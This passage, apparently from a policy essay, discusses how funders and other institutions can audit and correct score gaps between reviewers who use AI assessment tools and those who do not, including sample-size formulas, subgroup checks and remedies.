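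The right to disregard a tool can conflict with an institution's duty to treat similar cases alike, because Brandt and Adler may use that right differently without either doing anything wrong. The words "in any particular situation" suggest that a reviewer decides case by case rather than getting a permanent exemption. If so, a university could require every admissions officer to start with the tool, as long as each could set it aside for a given applicant.

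Administrative law has long dealt with a similar conflict between consistent rules and individual judgment. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a British ministry had discretion to make investment grants but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, ruling that a public body with many similar applications may adopt a precise rule as long as it is still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

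By analogy, a public funder could make the tool's score the normal starting point but could not forbid reviewers to depart from it when an application raises something new. It could ask for a written reason for each departure. The reason would have to be specific to the application, such as a pilot study the tool overlooked, because the funder would learn nothing from a stock phrase like the "flight risk" that Kentucky's judges could give.

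### An audit of the score gap

Under any of these arrangements, a funder should check whether aided and unaided reviewers score alike. It first needs to log which tool and version each reviewer used, what the tool showed, and whether the reviewer had settled on a score before seeing it. It should also ask reviewers whether they used private chatbots, and promise not to punish honest answers.

The funder then assigns each application in a random sample to one reviewer who uses AI and one who doesn't, and the two score it independently. If each application already has two or more reviewers, this takes no extra reviews, and the funder only has to change how it assigns reviewers.

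The choice of reviewers determines what the audit measures. If Adler and other regular users score the same applications as Brandt and other refusers, the difference in their scores is the gap applicants face, including any difference in how strict the two groups are. To measure the tool's effect alone, the funder needs reviewers who are willing to score some randomly chosen applications with it and others without it, so that differences in strictness largely cancel out.

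Without that switching, the funder can draw the wrong conclusion from a small number of reviewers. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, reviewers' general leniency had a variance of 0.24. With ten users and ten refusers, leniency alone would give the difference between the groups' average scores a standard error of 0.22 points, however many applications they scored. Such a difference would matter to this year's applicants, but the tool would not have caused it.

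To estimate the gap, the funder subtracts the unaided score from the aided score for each application and averages the differences. The number of applications it needs is

cases = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ gap)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size. In the earlier example, unaided scores had a standard deviation of 1 and aided scores 0.7. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the differences have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.7²), or 1.22. Detecting a gap of 0.3 points then takes (2.8 × 1.22 ÷ 0.3)², or about 130 double-reviewed applications. A one-point gap would take 12, and a gap of 0.1 points would take almost 1,200.

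The funder should replace the standard deviation of 1.22 with the one from its own scores. Kim and colleagues' interval for the 940 papers in ICML's within-paper comparison implies a standard deviation of about 1.08 on the conference's six-point scale. Using 1.08 would reduce the 130 to about 102.

A gap of 0.3 points can change the outcome for borderline applicants. If one reviewer decides alone and the pass mark is 6.5, an application that unaided reviewers would score at 6.5 on average has a 50 percent chance of passing when the reviewer works without the tool and a 67 percent chance when the reviewer uses it.

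Institutions that only approve or refuse need many more cases, because a yes or no contains less information than a score. If two officers would disagree on 23 percent of cases, as the NeurIPS committees did in 2021, the institution would need about 720 double-reviewed cases to have the same chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in approval rates.

Failing to find a gap does not prove there is none. With 130 applications, the 95 percent interval extends about 0.21 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.05 would be consistent with a true gap of 0.26. The funder should report the whole interval and decide in advance how large a gap it would tolerate.

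### Checking groups of applicants

An average gap of zero can hide opposite effects, so the next step is to estimate the gap separately for each group. In *Justice in Judgment*, Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) varied the author details given to language models reviewing papers, and the reviews consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. A funder whose tool is given applicants' affiliations should therefore compare the gap by university prestige, as well as by research field and demographic group.

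To detect a 0.3-point difference between the gaps for two equally large groups, the funder needs about 520 double-reviewed applications, four times as many as for the overall estimate. A small funder could combine several years of results if the tool had not changed much in that time. It should also limit the number of groups it tests, or it will eventually get an alarming result by chance.

### Responding to a large gap

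The right remedy depends on why regular users of the tool and refusers score differently. If the same people score no differently with the tool than without it, the gap exists because some reviewers are stricter than others, and changing the software would not help. The funder could adjust for each reviewer's usual severity, or put the same mix of strict and lenient reviewers on every panel.

If the gap between aided and unaided scores remains when reviewers switch groups, the tool is affecting their scores. The funder can hide the suggested score until reviewers have submitted their own, or remove it and keep only the summary. If the summary itself causes the gap, for instance by leaving out weaknesses, the funder should have the tool fixed or withdraw it. In the meantime, the funder can put the same number of aided reviewers on every panel.

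A panel can also subtract the average gap between aided and unaided scores from the aided ones. ICML planned to compensate in some way if its monitoring revealed systematic differences between its two policies. Subtraction works well only when the gap is about the same for every application. If the tool raises the scores of weak applications by a point and doesn't change those of strong ones, subtracting half a point from every aided score would leave the strong applications half a point too low.

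A funder with a fixed number of grants can make this correction without knowing which group of reviewers is right, because only the ranking matters. But an asylum office must apply a legal standard to each claim, so it needs to find out whether officers who use the tool are too generous or those who don't are too harsh. Senior officers could reread a sample of the cases on which the two groups disagreed, without knowing who had used the tool.

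If a gap harms one group of applicants, the funder should act faster and stop using the tool for decisions about all applicants until it understands the cause. Withdrawing it for that group alone would create another difference in treatment. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require institutions to suspend a high-risk system, and to notify its provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines.

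New rules don't help applicants whose cases the panel has already decided. The funder can give a fresh review under the corrected procedure to every application whose result would change if its score moved by the size of the gap. With a gap of 0.3 points and a pass mark of 6.5, those are the aided applications that scored from 6.5 to just under 6.8 and the unaided ones that scored from 6.2 to just under 6.5.
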